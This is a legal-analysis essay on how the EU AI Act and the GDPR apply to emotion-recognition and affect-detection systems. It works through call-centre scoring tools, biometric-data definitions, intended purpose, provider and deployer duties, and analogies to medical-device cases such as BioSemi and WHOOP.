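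The wording favours the vendor. The legislature wrote "or intentions" in one article and left it out of another, and courts usually assume that such differences mean something, especially when a breach carries heavy fines. The end of Recital 44, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces on its website, also describes a ban on systems that "detect the emotional state of individuals". But all eleven examples of "emotions or intentions" in Recital 18, from happiness to amusement, are emotions, so the legislature may not have thought of intentions as a separate category.

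The examples in the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not settle the matter. A supermarket or bank may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided that it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards. This condition suggests that tracking employees in this way would be unlawful, as the Commission's reading implies. But exam software that follows a student's gaze to catch cheating is permitted, although a student who keeps looking at a hidden phone presumably intends to cheat. The most likely explanation is that the software detects conduct that has already begun. A prediction that an agent will resign next month involves no such conduct, and the literal reading and the Commission's reading lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is banned.

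### The three versions in the call centre

Version C, which outputs "frustrated 0.82", is the easiest to classify. The European Commission's examples of banned uses include a call centre tracking its employees' anger with webcams and voice recognition. The disclaimer that scores do not reveal inner experience does not change the classification.

If the call centre used the same model on its callers, the ban would not apply. The system would be high-risk, and the call centre would have to inform callers before the analysis began and exclude its agents from the analysis. In a comparable case, where cameras filming a crowd inevitably also record security staff, the Commission expects deployers to avoid screening employees and to make sure that they suffer no disadvantage. Telephone software can exclude agents fairly easily if it records the two sides of a call on separate channels.

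How the Act treats Version B depends on how the developer produced the score. If the developer trained "vocal tension 0.8" on people's ratings of frustration, the warning about attitudes fits it closely. The police example supports this, because "aggressive posture" also describes the body but serves as evidence of a state of mind. If the score instead reflects muscular effort in the larynx, the developer can argue that it describes a physical state or a characteristic of the voice. That argument fails once someone treats the score as a sign that the agent is tense. For example, a supervisor who invites every agent scoring above 0.7 to a talk about staying calm has used the score to infer an emotion.

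Version A reports a raised voice, which Recital 18 lists as a readily apparent expression, so the output alone is outside the definition. The ranking is harder to classify because it depends on why the formula deducts points for loudness. If the reason is that customers complain about shouting, the call centre is in the same position as the broadcaster that counts smiles. But if points are deducted because the supervisor takes a raised voice to mean a lost temper, the expression is used to infer an emotion, and the exclusion no longer applies.

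In the second case, a person draws the inference, not the software. Recital 18 does not specify who has to draw it. Article 3(39) supports the maker's position, since it concerns the purpose of the AI system. Article 5(1)(f) is more ambiguous, because it prohibits "the use of AI systems to infer emotions", which can mean using a system that infers emotions or using a system in order to infer them. On the second reading, a supervisor who consults version A to find out who was angry breaks the ban, even though version A itself is lawful.

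The first reading is more natural, and the Commission adopts it when it lists "AI system to infer emotions" as a single condition. Version A is therefore probably outside the ban if the maker's documents and the call centre's practice both treat loudness as what matters. A training manual with instructions for supervisors to read a rise in pitch as frustration would weaken that position considerably, because it would be evidence of the system's intended purpose.

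The tool may even fall outside the Act, which applies only to AI systems. By definition, these infer from their input how to generate outputs. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls this definition intentionally broad. Even so, a program that computes pitch and loudness by fixed formulas arguably doesn't infer in this sense, and neither does a ranking that subtracts a fixed number of points for each loud minute. If a trained model produced the ranking, the maker would lose this argument, and version A would still be subject to Annex III, which separately lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. By avoiding emotion inference, the maker would have moved the tool from the prohibited category to the high-risk one, with duties that apply from December 2027.

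## Biometric data in EU law and the inputs it covers

The AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only systems that work from biometric data, so a system that plainly names emotions can still fall outside it if its input is of another kind. The EU definitions of biometric data that matter most for affect detection are Article 4(14) of the GDPR and Article 3(34) of the AI Act. Their wording is almost identical, but the AI Act omits the GDPR's requirement that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. A vendor's argument that it identifies nobody depends on that requirement.

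### Two definitions compared

| Phrase | GDPR | AI Act | In the call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| "personal data" | Yes | Yes | The agent works under her own login |
| "resulting from specific technical processing" | Yes | Yes | Software computes pitch from the recording |
| relating to "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" | Yes | Yes | A voice depends on the larynx and on habits of speech |
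| "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person | Yes | No | Many people speak at 244 vibrations per second, but a detailed voice profile may fit only one |
| "such as facial images or dactyloscopic data" (fingerprints) | Yes | Yes | These are examples, so a voice can qualify too |

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "specific technical processing". Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2022) argue in *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* that under the GDPR it starts only when software extracts features, because Recital 51 treats photographs as biometric data only when they are processed by technical means that allow unique identification. By the same logic, the agent's recording is not yet biometric data under the AI Act, but the pitch value in version A is. A maker who explains how its software turns a voice into measurements is therefore describing the processing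 that the definition requires.

"We identify nobody" can mean that the data could not single anyone out, or that they could but the company does not use them that way. Only the first meaning takes the data outside the GDPR's definition of biometric data in Article 4(14), which depends on what the data allow. Version A's pitch and loudness figures clearly fall outside the definition, since thousands of people could have produced them. A stored profile of the agent's voice falls within it, because software could use the profile to recognise her next week. The company can still say that it never uses the profile for recognition, but that is a defence to Article 9(1), the ban on processing special-category data, which covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone. As Bisztray and colleagues point out, a company can therefore lawfully hold data that would confirm a person's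 identity without the protection of Article 9.

Under the AI Act, both meanings of the sentence fail. The European Commission explains in its 2026 draft guidelines that the legislature left the GDPR's phrase on unique identification out of the Act's definition of biometric data to cover systems that do not identify or verify anyone. It adds that it does not matter whether the call-centre software that gauges customers' satisfaction is meant to identify them. *EU biometric data regulation* (Kindt, 2025) likewise attributes the new definition to the wish to regulate emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. It describes the GDPR's definition as an additional layer.

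The text of Recital 14 of the AI Act and the Act's drafting history both weigh against reading the identification requirement back into the definition of biometric data. A vendor could argue for that reading because the official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, says courts should read the term "in light of" the GDPR's definition. But the recital's next sentence lists emotion recognition separately from identification among the things that biometric data make possible. According to Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data*, the Commission's original proposal copied the GDPR's definition in full and called for a consistent reading of the two. The legislature then deleted the identification phrase and replaced the call for consistency with the weaker "in light of".

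Sumer and colleagues nonetheless expect confusion, because both definitions can apply to the same facial image. An employer could truthfully write "we process no biometric data" in a GDPR privacy notice while using a system that uses biometric data as the AI Act defines it.

### Typing rhythm and typed words

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats inferring emotion from how a person types as based on biometric data, but not inferring it from what the text says. If a customer service agent types "As I have already explained twice" in a chat window, software that infers her emotion from how many milliseconds she holds down each key and how long she pauses between keys would be using biometric data, while software that infers it only from the words would not.

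The Commission reasons that behavioural biometrics concern movements and motor skills, including involuntary motions and their rhythm and pressure. Its examples include gait, signatures, eye movements and heartbeats, and its 2026 draft adds click patterns. The draft also adds stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to the techniques that do not use biometric data, even though stylometry can reveal who wrote an anonymous letter and a few keystroke timings identify nobody. The distinction depends on whether the data measure the body, not on how well they identify a person or how much they reveal about her feelings. An agent who writes "I can't take this any more" reveals more about her feelings than her keystroke timings could, yet on the Commission's reading her employer may have the sentence analysed for emotion but not the timings.

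The Commission's example of text analysis is narrow. It concerns the style or tone "of a certain article", and rating an article's tone is different from rating its author's mood. However, the 2025 guidelines also exclude, in general terms, all systems that infer emotions from anything other than biometric data. This exclusion probably covers systems that infer emotions from an employee's chat messages.

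Some records are harder to classify. A count of deleted characters comes from how the agent types, so it resembles typing rhythm more than content. The delay before she replies to a customer comes from the server's log and may only reflect a slow customer database. An emoji is content, although it may be better evidence of her mood than either the deletions or the delay.

### A call, its transcript and a model that receives both

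A system that infers frustration from the pitch, loudness or tempo of a voice on a phone call uses biometric data, whoever is speaking. If the maker converts the call to text and analyses only the words, the analysis no longer uses biometric data.

Under Article 3(34), biometric data must result from technical processing and relate to a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics. On a literal reading, a transcript of spoken words arguably meets the first condition but not the second, because "I'll check your invoice" is the same text whoever said it. The Commission's treatment of typed text supports this conclusion. But many transcripts also describe how the agent spoke, with entries such as "sighs", "raises her voice" or "pauses for four seconds". A language model that reads these entries is working partly from biometric data in written form.

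A vendor could split the work between one program that annotates the call and another that infers the emotion from the annotated text. For high-risk classification, the European Commission's draft treats several AI systems with a combined purpose as one, so that vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting the design. Applied as broadly as possible, this principle would also cover emotion inference from a plain transcript, because the combined system takes in a voice and outputs an emotion. A more sensible test is whether any information about how the agent spoke reaches the step that infers her emotion.

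Suppose the maker sends both the recording and the transcript to a language model that accepts audio, and asks it how frustrated the agent was. The maker may say that the model relied on the words. Article 3(39) requires the inference to be made "on the basis of" biometric data, but not solely on that basis. The legislature used "solely" in the Act's ban on predicting crimes from profiling, so its absence from Article 3(39) suggests that a contribution from the voice is enough.

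An auditor could test whether the agent's voice affects the score by having a flat synthetic voice read the transcript and running the model on that recording. If "frustrated 0.82" falls to 0.40, the agent's voice accounted for about half the score. If the scores hardly change over several hundred calls, the maker has a good argument that they don't depend on the voice, but it also has little reason to keep sending the recordings. Sending only the transcript would be a real change to the system, even if the output kept the label "frustrated".

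The same distinction applies to AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to for company. The Commission's draft does not generally class language-based companions as high-risk, but a companion meant to infer feelings from voice or video calls may be an emotion recognition system.

### The missing word in the workplace ban

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work. It does not mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system". Read literally, it makes a frustration score computed from an agent's words as illegal as one computed from her voice. Using a transcript avoids the ban only if the article is limited to biometric data.

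The European Commission's argument from consistency would extend the ban to intentions, but it would also limit the ban to biometric data. Kindt also describes the ban as one on inference from biometric data. Recital 44 gives this reading some support, because its sentence on discriminatory and intrusive effects refers to systems that use biometric data. The recital's concern about how expressions vary between cultures also applies better to faces and voices than to sentences.

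The best argument against the Commission's view that Article 5(1)(f) covers only biometric data is the wording of the next ban in the list. Article 5(1)(g), on sorting people by race, religion and similar traits, expressly applies to categorisation "based on their biometric data". The drafters evidently knew how to write this limit, and they did not include it in Article 5(1)(f). Article 5(1)(f) also exists partly because employers have power over their staff, and they have that power whether the software analyses an employee's voice or her e-mails.

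The omission may be left over from the negotiations. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted an amendment, quoted by Sumer and colleagues, that banned "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" and did not mention biometric data. The final article kept that phrase and shortened the list of places where the ban applies. The Commission's guidelines therefore support a vendor of a text-only tool for employers, but they are non-binding, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

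### Anonymous, aggregated or deleted at once

Both definitions cover only personal data, which the AI Act defines as the GDPR does, as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Measurements that a vendor can prove are anonymous therefore fall outside both. Proving anonymity is much harder than proving that a pitch value fits thousands of people, because any means of identification counts, including a login, a seat number or a staff rota.

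In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a website visitor's changing internet address is personal data if the website operator has legal means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the visitor. The case involved German government websites, and only the internet providers knew the visitors' names. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*, a legal commentary, describes the Court's test as relative and dependent on context.

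The Court developed the test in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link them to the commenters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that their data would go to a third party.

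According to the press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person. A recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned even though the sender can. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller, the party responsible for the processing, could identify them when it collected their data, not on whether the recipient, Deloitte, could do so later. The Court also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the person who expresses them.

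The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data exactly as the GDPR does, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes. The most important point for vendors is that the same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. This is the "relative approach" in the title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*.

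Suppose the call centre sends recordings to the vendor under codes such as "agent 4471" and keeps the staff list. The call centre can identify the speakers, so it has to inform its agents, and the scores it receives are personal data, even if the vendor cannot tell who is speaking. The vendor may also be handling personal data. In *Scania* (2023), the Court held that vehicle identification numbers can indirectly be personal data for a manufacturer that passes them to companies able to link them to a person. A vendor that returns scores to an employer with a staff list is in a similar position.

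Kindt goes further, arguing that biometric data in principle cannot be anonymised. This is plausible for a recording, since a colleague would recognise the voice. It is less convincing for "pitch up 22%" without a code or time, which could belong to anyone. Kindt was also writing before the SRB judgment. The legislature may also change the test. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides that predates the final approval of the AI Act amendments in 2026, reports ongoing negotiations on a proposal to write a context-based definition of personal data into law.

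Outside the workplace, some vendors defend their systems on the ground that they store data only briefly. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by people's age, gender and mood, and shops that record the emotions they observe in customers. Providers usually argue that they store only anonymous data, which "belong to no one", and some EU data protection authorities seem to agree.

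A company is unlikely to avoid the GDPR just by deleting facial data quickly. The regulation sets no minimum duration for processing and expressly counts erasure as processing, so a company that deletes facial data after 50 milliseconds has still processed it. In *Bridges* (2019), the High Court of England and Wales held that police facial recognition processed the personal data of passers-by even though the police deleted their facial data almost immediately when there was no match. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, takes the same view of cameras that match a face only briefly.

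But those systems compare faces with a list of known people. An operator has a better argument if its billboard has no such list, stores nothing and never shows the images to staff, because under *Breyer* there may be no one with a realistic way to identify the passer-by. If a court accepted this, the billboard would process no biometric data, and the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would not apply to it even if it openly inferred sadness. The call centre cannot use this argument because it keeps the score next to the agent's name, even if it deletes the recording within milliseconds.

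Averages can also reveal individual scores. Suppose a dashboard shows that five agents had a mean tension score of 0.50 during one shift. If the supervisor filters out one agent and the mean falls to 0.40, that agent's score must be 5 × 0.50 − 4 × 0.40 = 0.90. Even if the dashboard blocks such filters, the software has to score each agent before it can compute the average.

The European Commission's distinction between general crowd noise and the screening of individual spectators depends first on whether the input is personal data. The Commission regards a system that checks for "many angry faces" as inferring the emotions of individuals, but it does not discuss, in this example or the later concert one, whether anyone could identify them. It apparently assumes that a face in a crowd is personal data. This is reasonable for stored video, but after *EDPS v SRB* a vendor whose cameras discard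 every image could challenge it.

### What Parliament's version would have covered

The European Parliament had proposed a definition that would have removed this argument. The idea came from a study commissioned by one of Parliament's policy departments and published in August 2021, according to Pingen's *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021). Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling* reports that the study recommended separating emotion recognition from the GDPR's concept of biometric data and introducing the term "biometrics-based data". The Commission's 2021 proposal still required unique identification, so its definition would have excluded software that detected anger in voices but could not tell the speakers apart.

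To solve this problem, the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the identification requirement from the AI Act's draft definition of biometric data in November 2022. Parliament instead kept the GDPR's definition in its text of 14 June 2023 and added a second category, biometric-based data. Sumer and colleagues print the versions side by side, and the final Article 3(34) matches the Council's. The Act therefore covers systems that identify nobody, which was Parliament's main aim, but it omits several other parts of Parliament's text.

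Parliament's new category covered "data" rather than "personal data", so the billboard's owner could not have avoided it by proving that passers-by were anonymous. It also referred to a person's "signals" where the final text has "characteristics". Sumer and colleagues consider "signals" the broader word, and Bisztray and colleagues had already noted that "characteristic" suggests something distinctive about a person. A vendor who said that its product only measured signals would have been using the legal definition's own term.

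Parliament also defined emotion recognition more broadly, to cover "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions of individuals or groups" (quoted in Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga). The word "groups" would have made it harder to defend a system that measures a crowd's mood by arguing that it scores no particular person. "States of mind" would have directly covered proxy labels such as "engagement" and "attention", whereas a regulator now has to show that the label stands for an emotion or intention. But losing focus is also a state of mind, so a camera that warns distracted lorry drivers might have become a high-risk system.

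Parliament's text listed "key strikes" among its examples of biometric-based data, but it required a bodily or behavioural signal, so it did not cover the content of typed messages or transcripts. Some later proposals would regulate emotion inference from any source.

The ban also became narrower. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on its 2023 position, Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and schools. The final Article 5(1)(f) covers only workplaces and schools. Parliament's version would probably have banned the police cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", but the final Act allows the police to use them if both the police and the provider meet the high-risk duties.

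## Intended purpose, actual use and who answers for the inference

Whether a loudness score is a plain measurement or part of an emotion recognition system depends on the system's purpose. The AI Act lets the provider define that purpose first, but limits the provider's choice, because otherwise a provider could escape the Act through the wording of its manual.

### How a provider sets the purpose

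Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for particular tasks, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 equate that phrase with the intended purpose. If the intended purpose includes none of those tasks, the system is not high-risk under Annex III, even if it could perform one of them well.

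This approach comes from product safety law. A manufacturer has to show that a product is safe for its purpose before any customer has used it, so the manufacturer's own description is the best available evidence of that purpose. Under the AI Act, the provider also classifies its own system. If the maker of the call-centre tool writes that the software reports pitch and loudness for testing headsets, and everything else it publishes is consistent with that, the tool stays off the list.

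A provider can't take a system off the list by having a person approve each result. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it.

### When a sales page outweighs a disclaimer

Sales materials help define a tool's intended purpose. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. If the call-centre tool's terms exclude emotion recognition but its brochure shows a screen headed "Spot frustrated agents early", a regulator would rely on the brochure.

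Vague marketing has a similar effect. The Commission's draft treats a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This could affect services that offer hundreds of expression labels to any customer.

Some existing disclaimers would do little under this test. Amazon forbids customers to use its face-analysis service in ways that violate the AI Act, but this does not exclude high-risk emotion recognition, which complies with the Act if the companies involved meet their duties. Hume AI warns that its scores are not a direct readout of experience, but this warning is about accuracy and does not rule out any use.

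A vendor could object that the Commission's draft replaces the provider's intention with a test of what the product can do. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, and the Commission acknowledges in the draft that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet it relies on what is foreseeable to widen that purpose. The objection is weak for a company that advertises its product "for any application", since it has invited every use. It is stronger for a supplier that describes one use and does not mention the others.

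### The customer's own use

Article 5 bans using certain systems as well as selling them. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "use" to include any misuse, foreseeable or not. An employer that infers its staff's emotions therefore breaks the ban even if the vendor's terms exclude that use. The vendor may be right that the customer is the one making the inferences, but this argument protects only the vendor. The employer is the responsible deployer, not the supervisor who opens the dashboard, and it remains responsible if a contractor runs the system on its behalf.

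The Commission also expects providers not to sell systems that are reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards where these are feasible and proportionate. In a footnote to its guidelines, it goes further and suggests that, at the point of sale, it is enough that the technology "is capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, this would make the intended purpose nearly irrelevant to Article 5(1)(f). But elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where customers will use its emotion functions, and may respond by excluding prohibited uses and giving proper instructions. This later position is more convincing than the footnote, especially as the Commission also wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because of the high fines.

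Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one so that it remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that buys smile-detection software intended for timing photographs and uses it to score customer satisfaction has created an emotion recognition system and becomes its provider.

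If the bank scored its cashiers instead, Article 25 would not help it, because no amount of documentation makes a banned system lawful.

### Splitting the work between programs

A vendor might split its product so that one program measures faces or annotates calls and another interprets the results. The European Commission's draft would treat the two programs as one system for high-risk classification if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The draft extends this rule to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption when it is part of such a combination.

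A component stays outside the high-risk rules if it is separable, is put into service independently and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose. A face tracker that animates cartoon characters meets all three conditions. The same tracker contributes to a high-risk purpose once its output feeds a program that scores customers' anger.

The draft explains how to classify the combination, but not who its provider is. If one company designs both programs, that company is clearly the provider. If two unrelated companies sell them and a customer connects them, the customer is the most likely provider, because it chose the configuration. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

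The rule on split systems also applies only to high-risk classification. The general part of the 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices has no equivalent rule, although the guidelines count integrating a system into larger processes as "use". That would cover an employer who connects two harmless-looking programs to infer emotions, but it doesn't establish what either supplier has done wrong.

### The exemption for minor tasks

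Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare an assessment. Recital 53 gives the example of a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data". This is the Act's most attractive provision for a company making the measurement claim, which could argue that it only turns a video into a table of muscle movements.

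The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. It does not count scoring or ranking input data as a narrow procedural task, or producing a specific evaluation of a case as mere preparation. A system that compiles monthly attendance reports from entries employees made themselves, without scoring or flagging anyone, does qualify.

Profiling rules out the exemption even for a narrow task. The Act borrows the GDPR definition, under which profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, health or performance at work. Affect detection is nearly always automated and nearly always uses personal data, so whether it counts as profiling usually depends on whether it aims to evaluate the person. The Commission notes that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because an evaluation has to include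 some prediction, assessment or judgement. On this view, "brow lowered 0.35" may not be profiling by itself, but "frustrated 0.82" is, as is a tension score used to assess an agent.

To claim the exemption, the provider also has to document why the system falls under Annex III, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile anyone, and then register it in an EU database. A vendor that insists its product has never been emotion recognition would therefore have to concede that it is, so it will usually prefer to say that Annex III does not apply at all.

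Article 80 lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, re-examine a system that its provider has exempted from the high-risk rules. They can order the provider to comply with those rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system in order to circumvent them. Because the fine requires that intent, a provider that made an honest mistake is more likely to receive only an order. But Article 80 addresses providers that have claimed the exemption. A vendor that never claimed it does not appear in any database, and an authority may learn of the product only through a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file.

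Article 99 caps fines for breaching most provider and deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, less than half the maximum for a banned practice. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. Large companies face the higher of the two figures and small ones the lower. The fine for misleading information is the most direct sanction against relabelling. If an authority asks what "vocal tension" measures and the maker answers "effort in the larynx", although it trained the model on ratings of frustration, the maker can be fined for that answer.

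### From muscle scores to a morale dashboard

Suppose a supplier sells software that measures facial action units in video calls. An integrator combines the scores into a "morale" index and sells it to employers as a dashboard. A call centre buys the dashboard, runs it during weekly video meetings and uses the index in annual appraisals.

| Company | What it adds | Result for one agent |
|---|---|---|
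| Supplier | Detects action units | Lowered brow 0.35, raised lip corners 0.15 |
| Integrator | Computes 50 + 100 × (lip corners − brow) | Morale 30 out of 100 |
| Employer | Marks everyone below 40 as "low commitment" | A worse appraisal |

The supplier reports only readily apparent expressions, so its legal position depends on the uses described in its documents. If they describe animation and research on facial paralysis, the product is neither banned nor high-risk. If the supplier promises results "for any application" in them, the product is probably high-risk under the Commission's draft. If a sales presentation shows integrators how to build a morale index for offices, the supplier is promoting emotion inference at work and risks breaking the ban itself.

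The inference happens in the integrator's formula, which converts a lowered brow into low morale. The integrator develops the dashboard and sells it under its own name, so it is a provider even without Article 25. The European Commission treats emotion recognition that assesses employees' motivation or job satisfaction as prohibited, which weakens any argument that "morale" is not an emotion. In a closer example, the Commission says that systems monitoring the "emotional tone" of hybrid teams from voices and images in video calls are banned, even though they typically serve to prevent conflict.

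The dashboard the integrator sells includes the supplier's trained model, and the product as a whole infers morale from faces. The integrator would therefore not avoid the ban by pointing out that its own formula is simple arithmetic and not an AI system. It breaks the ban as soon as it puts the dashboard on the market, even if no employer has used it yet.

The call centre is the deployer and breaks the ban by using the dashboard. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the inference whether or not a decision follows, so the use would be illegal even without the appraisals. The appraisals make the harm worse and rule out the Commission's allowance for personal training.

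Suppose the call centre abandons the index and grades agents on how often they smile at customers during video calls. Like the broadcaster that counts its presenters' smiles, it could say that it infers no emotion. But under a footnote in the European Commission's 2026 draft, systems that measure "muscle movement, fatigue, brain waves or heart rate" may be high-risk if an employer uses those indicators to monitor or evaluate performance. The call centre would then still have a high-risk system, as it did with version A's ranking. If the supplier never intended this use, the call centre also becomes the provider under Article 25.

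### A supplier that forbids emotion uses

If the supplier's contract now forbids any inference of emotions and any monitoring of workers, and its manuals, website and sales staff all keep to this, the supplier's own position improves considerably. The listed uses are then outside the product's intended purpose, and the morale dashboard is a misuse of it.

The exclusion also benefits the supplier under Article 25(2). When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, that provision requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. With the exclusion in place, the call centre that grades smiles would have to document a neural network that it did not train and cannot inspect. It could hardly do this without the supplier's help, so the exclusion may stop the use in practice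 even if the supplier never enforces it.

The supplier's ban on emotion uses means that the integrator breaches its contract as well as the AI Act. Adding its own restriction, such as "not for use in appraisals", would not help the integrator, because the dashboard would still infer emotions at work. The call centre may be able to recover its losses from the integrator under their contract, but the AI Act's prohibition applies to the call centre whatever the supplier's terms exclude.

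Even after the contract is signed, the European Commission expects a provider to act when it learns that a particular customer is misusing its system, for example through a report or checks on its own platform. Providers do not have to monitor customers generally, and doing so would go too far. But a provider that delivers its scores through an online interface might notice an account whose company name suggests that it uses the scores to assess morale.

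The text of Article 5 supports this duty only indirectly. It prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, none of which clearly describes a supplier that learns of a misuse and keeps supplying the system. Continued supply would still be evidence of the supplier's actual intent. So would helpfully answering a support request about which action units best indicate low morale, because Article 3(12) counts the provider's "statements" as well as its brochures.

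### Staff in view of systems aimed at others

A system aimed at customers or spectators often records employees too. Read literally, Article 5(1)(f) would also protect the customers in a shop, because it covers the emotions "of a natural person in the areas of workplace" and a shop is a workplace. The European Commission avoids this result by relying on the reason for the ban, which is the imbalance of power between employers and staff. It therefore considers emotion recognition on customers to be outside the ban, along with its use by doctors examining patients.

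When the same cameras also capture employees, such as stadium security staff or medical workers, the Commission treats the system as outside the ban as long as its main aim is not to assess those employees' emotions. The deployer must still avoid screening staff and ensure that they are not disadvantaged.

The Commission is stricter about the bank that looks for robbers, which may not track its employees at all. The difference may come from the setting, since a bank can point its cameras away from the counter more easily than a stadium can keep its stewards out of the crowd. A careful employer would follow the stricter rule wherever the setting allows it.

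How an employer excludes its staff also matters. Software that recognises cashiers' faces to skip them has to store a face template for each cashier, which is the kind of identifying data that the GDPR protects most strictly. An employer can avoid the need for templates by having the software skip anyone in a green uniform. The Commission's 2026 draft similarly says that following a person with a red scarf does not involve biometric data.

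The allowance is easy to abuse if the system keeps staff scores. Suppose a shop films the till to measure customers' satisfaction, and the software also stores a score for the cashier. If a customer complains and the manager looks up how annoyed the cashier seemed, the shop is using the system to infer an employee's emotions, whatever its original objective. Deleting staff scores immediately would prevent this far better than a policy against looking at them.

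The case is harder when a call centre analyses only its callers' voices, infers how satisfied each caller is and ranks agents by the average. On its wording, the ban on inferring employees' emotions does not apply, because the emotions are the callers'. But the ranking affects an agent's job as directly as a score of her own voice would, and an agent who handles complaints all day will rank lower than one who books holidays. The Commission's condition that employees suffer no disadvantage was written for incidental screening, and a court might not extend it to this ranking. If the condition does apply, the ranking fails it. Either way, the ranking would fall under Annex III as a system for evaluating workers, and the high-risk rules on emotion recognition would also apply to the analysis of the callers' voices.

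### A brain recorder and a fitness band

Makers of medical devices have argued for years that their products only measure, because device law also depends on purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted the argument in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (C-219/11, 2012). BioSemi sold a system that records electrical activity in the brain, and a competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop it from selling the system without certification as a medical device. The directive then in force covered products for investigating "a physiological process", as BioSemi's system plainly did, but BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

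The judgment helps the maker of version A, the plain pitch and loudness report, because it shows that EU product law can leave a measuring instrument unregulated even though a customer could put it to a regulated use. It is less useful to the maker of a frustration score. BioSemi could admit everything its machine did and still deny a medical purpose, because recording a brain signal is separate from diagnosing a patient. Under the AI Act, however, the regulated purpose is inferring the emotion, and a system does that when it outputs "frustrated 0.82".

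The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a similar defence in 2025, then partly retreated. The case concerned Blood Pressure Insights, a feature of WHOOP's fitness bands. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, users calibrate the feature once with a blood-pressure cuff, and the band then estimates their blood pressure every morning from heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP described it as a wellness feature, designed "not to diagnose or treat any condition".

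The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, classified WHOOP's blood pressure feature as an unauthorised medical device. US rules determine intended use from the seller's objective intent, as shown by its statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The agency's main argument was that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights and a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range. The agency found that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and added that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

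WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*. Karow, a consultant to device companies, objects in her commentary *WHOOP, There It Is* that by the FDA's logic bathroom scales would also be medical devices, because weight is inherently associated with obesity. But she also criticizes WHOOP for selling the feature in its most expensive subscription together with functions that the FDA had cleared as medical. In her view, this suggested to customers that the feature had medical credibility, while WHOOP denied this to the regulator.

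In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on wellness products. According to Karow, the guidance allows optical blood-pressure estimates as wellness features if the company does not call them medical-grade, but does not settle whether a display may use colour coding. WHOOP later changed the product. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the company had adjusted the dial's boundaries so that nobody would think the feature classified blood pressure clinically. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, ended the dispute for the feature "as modified".

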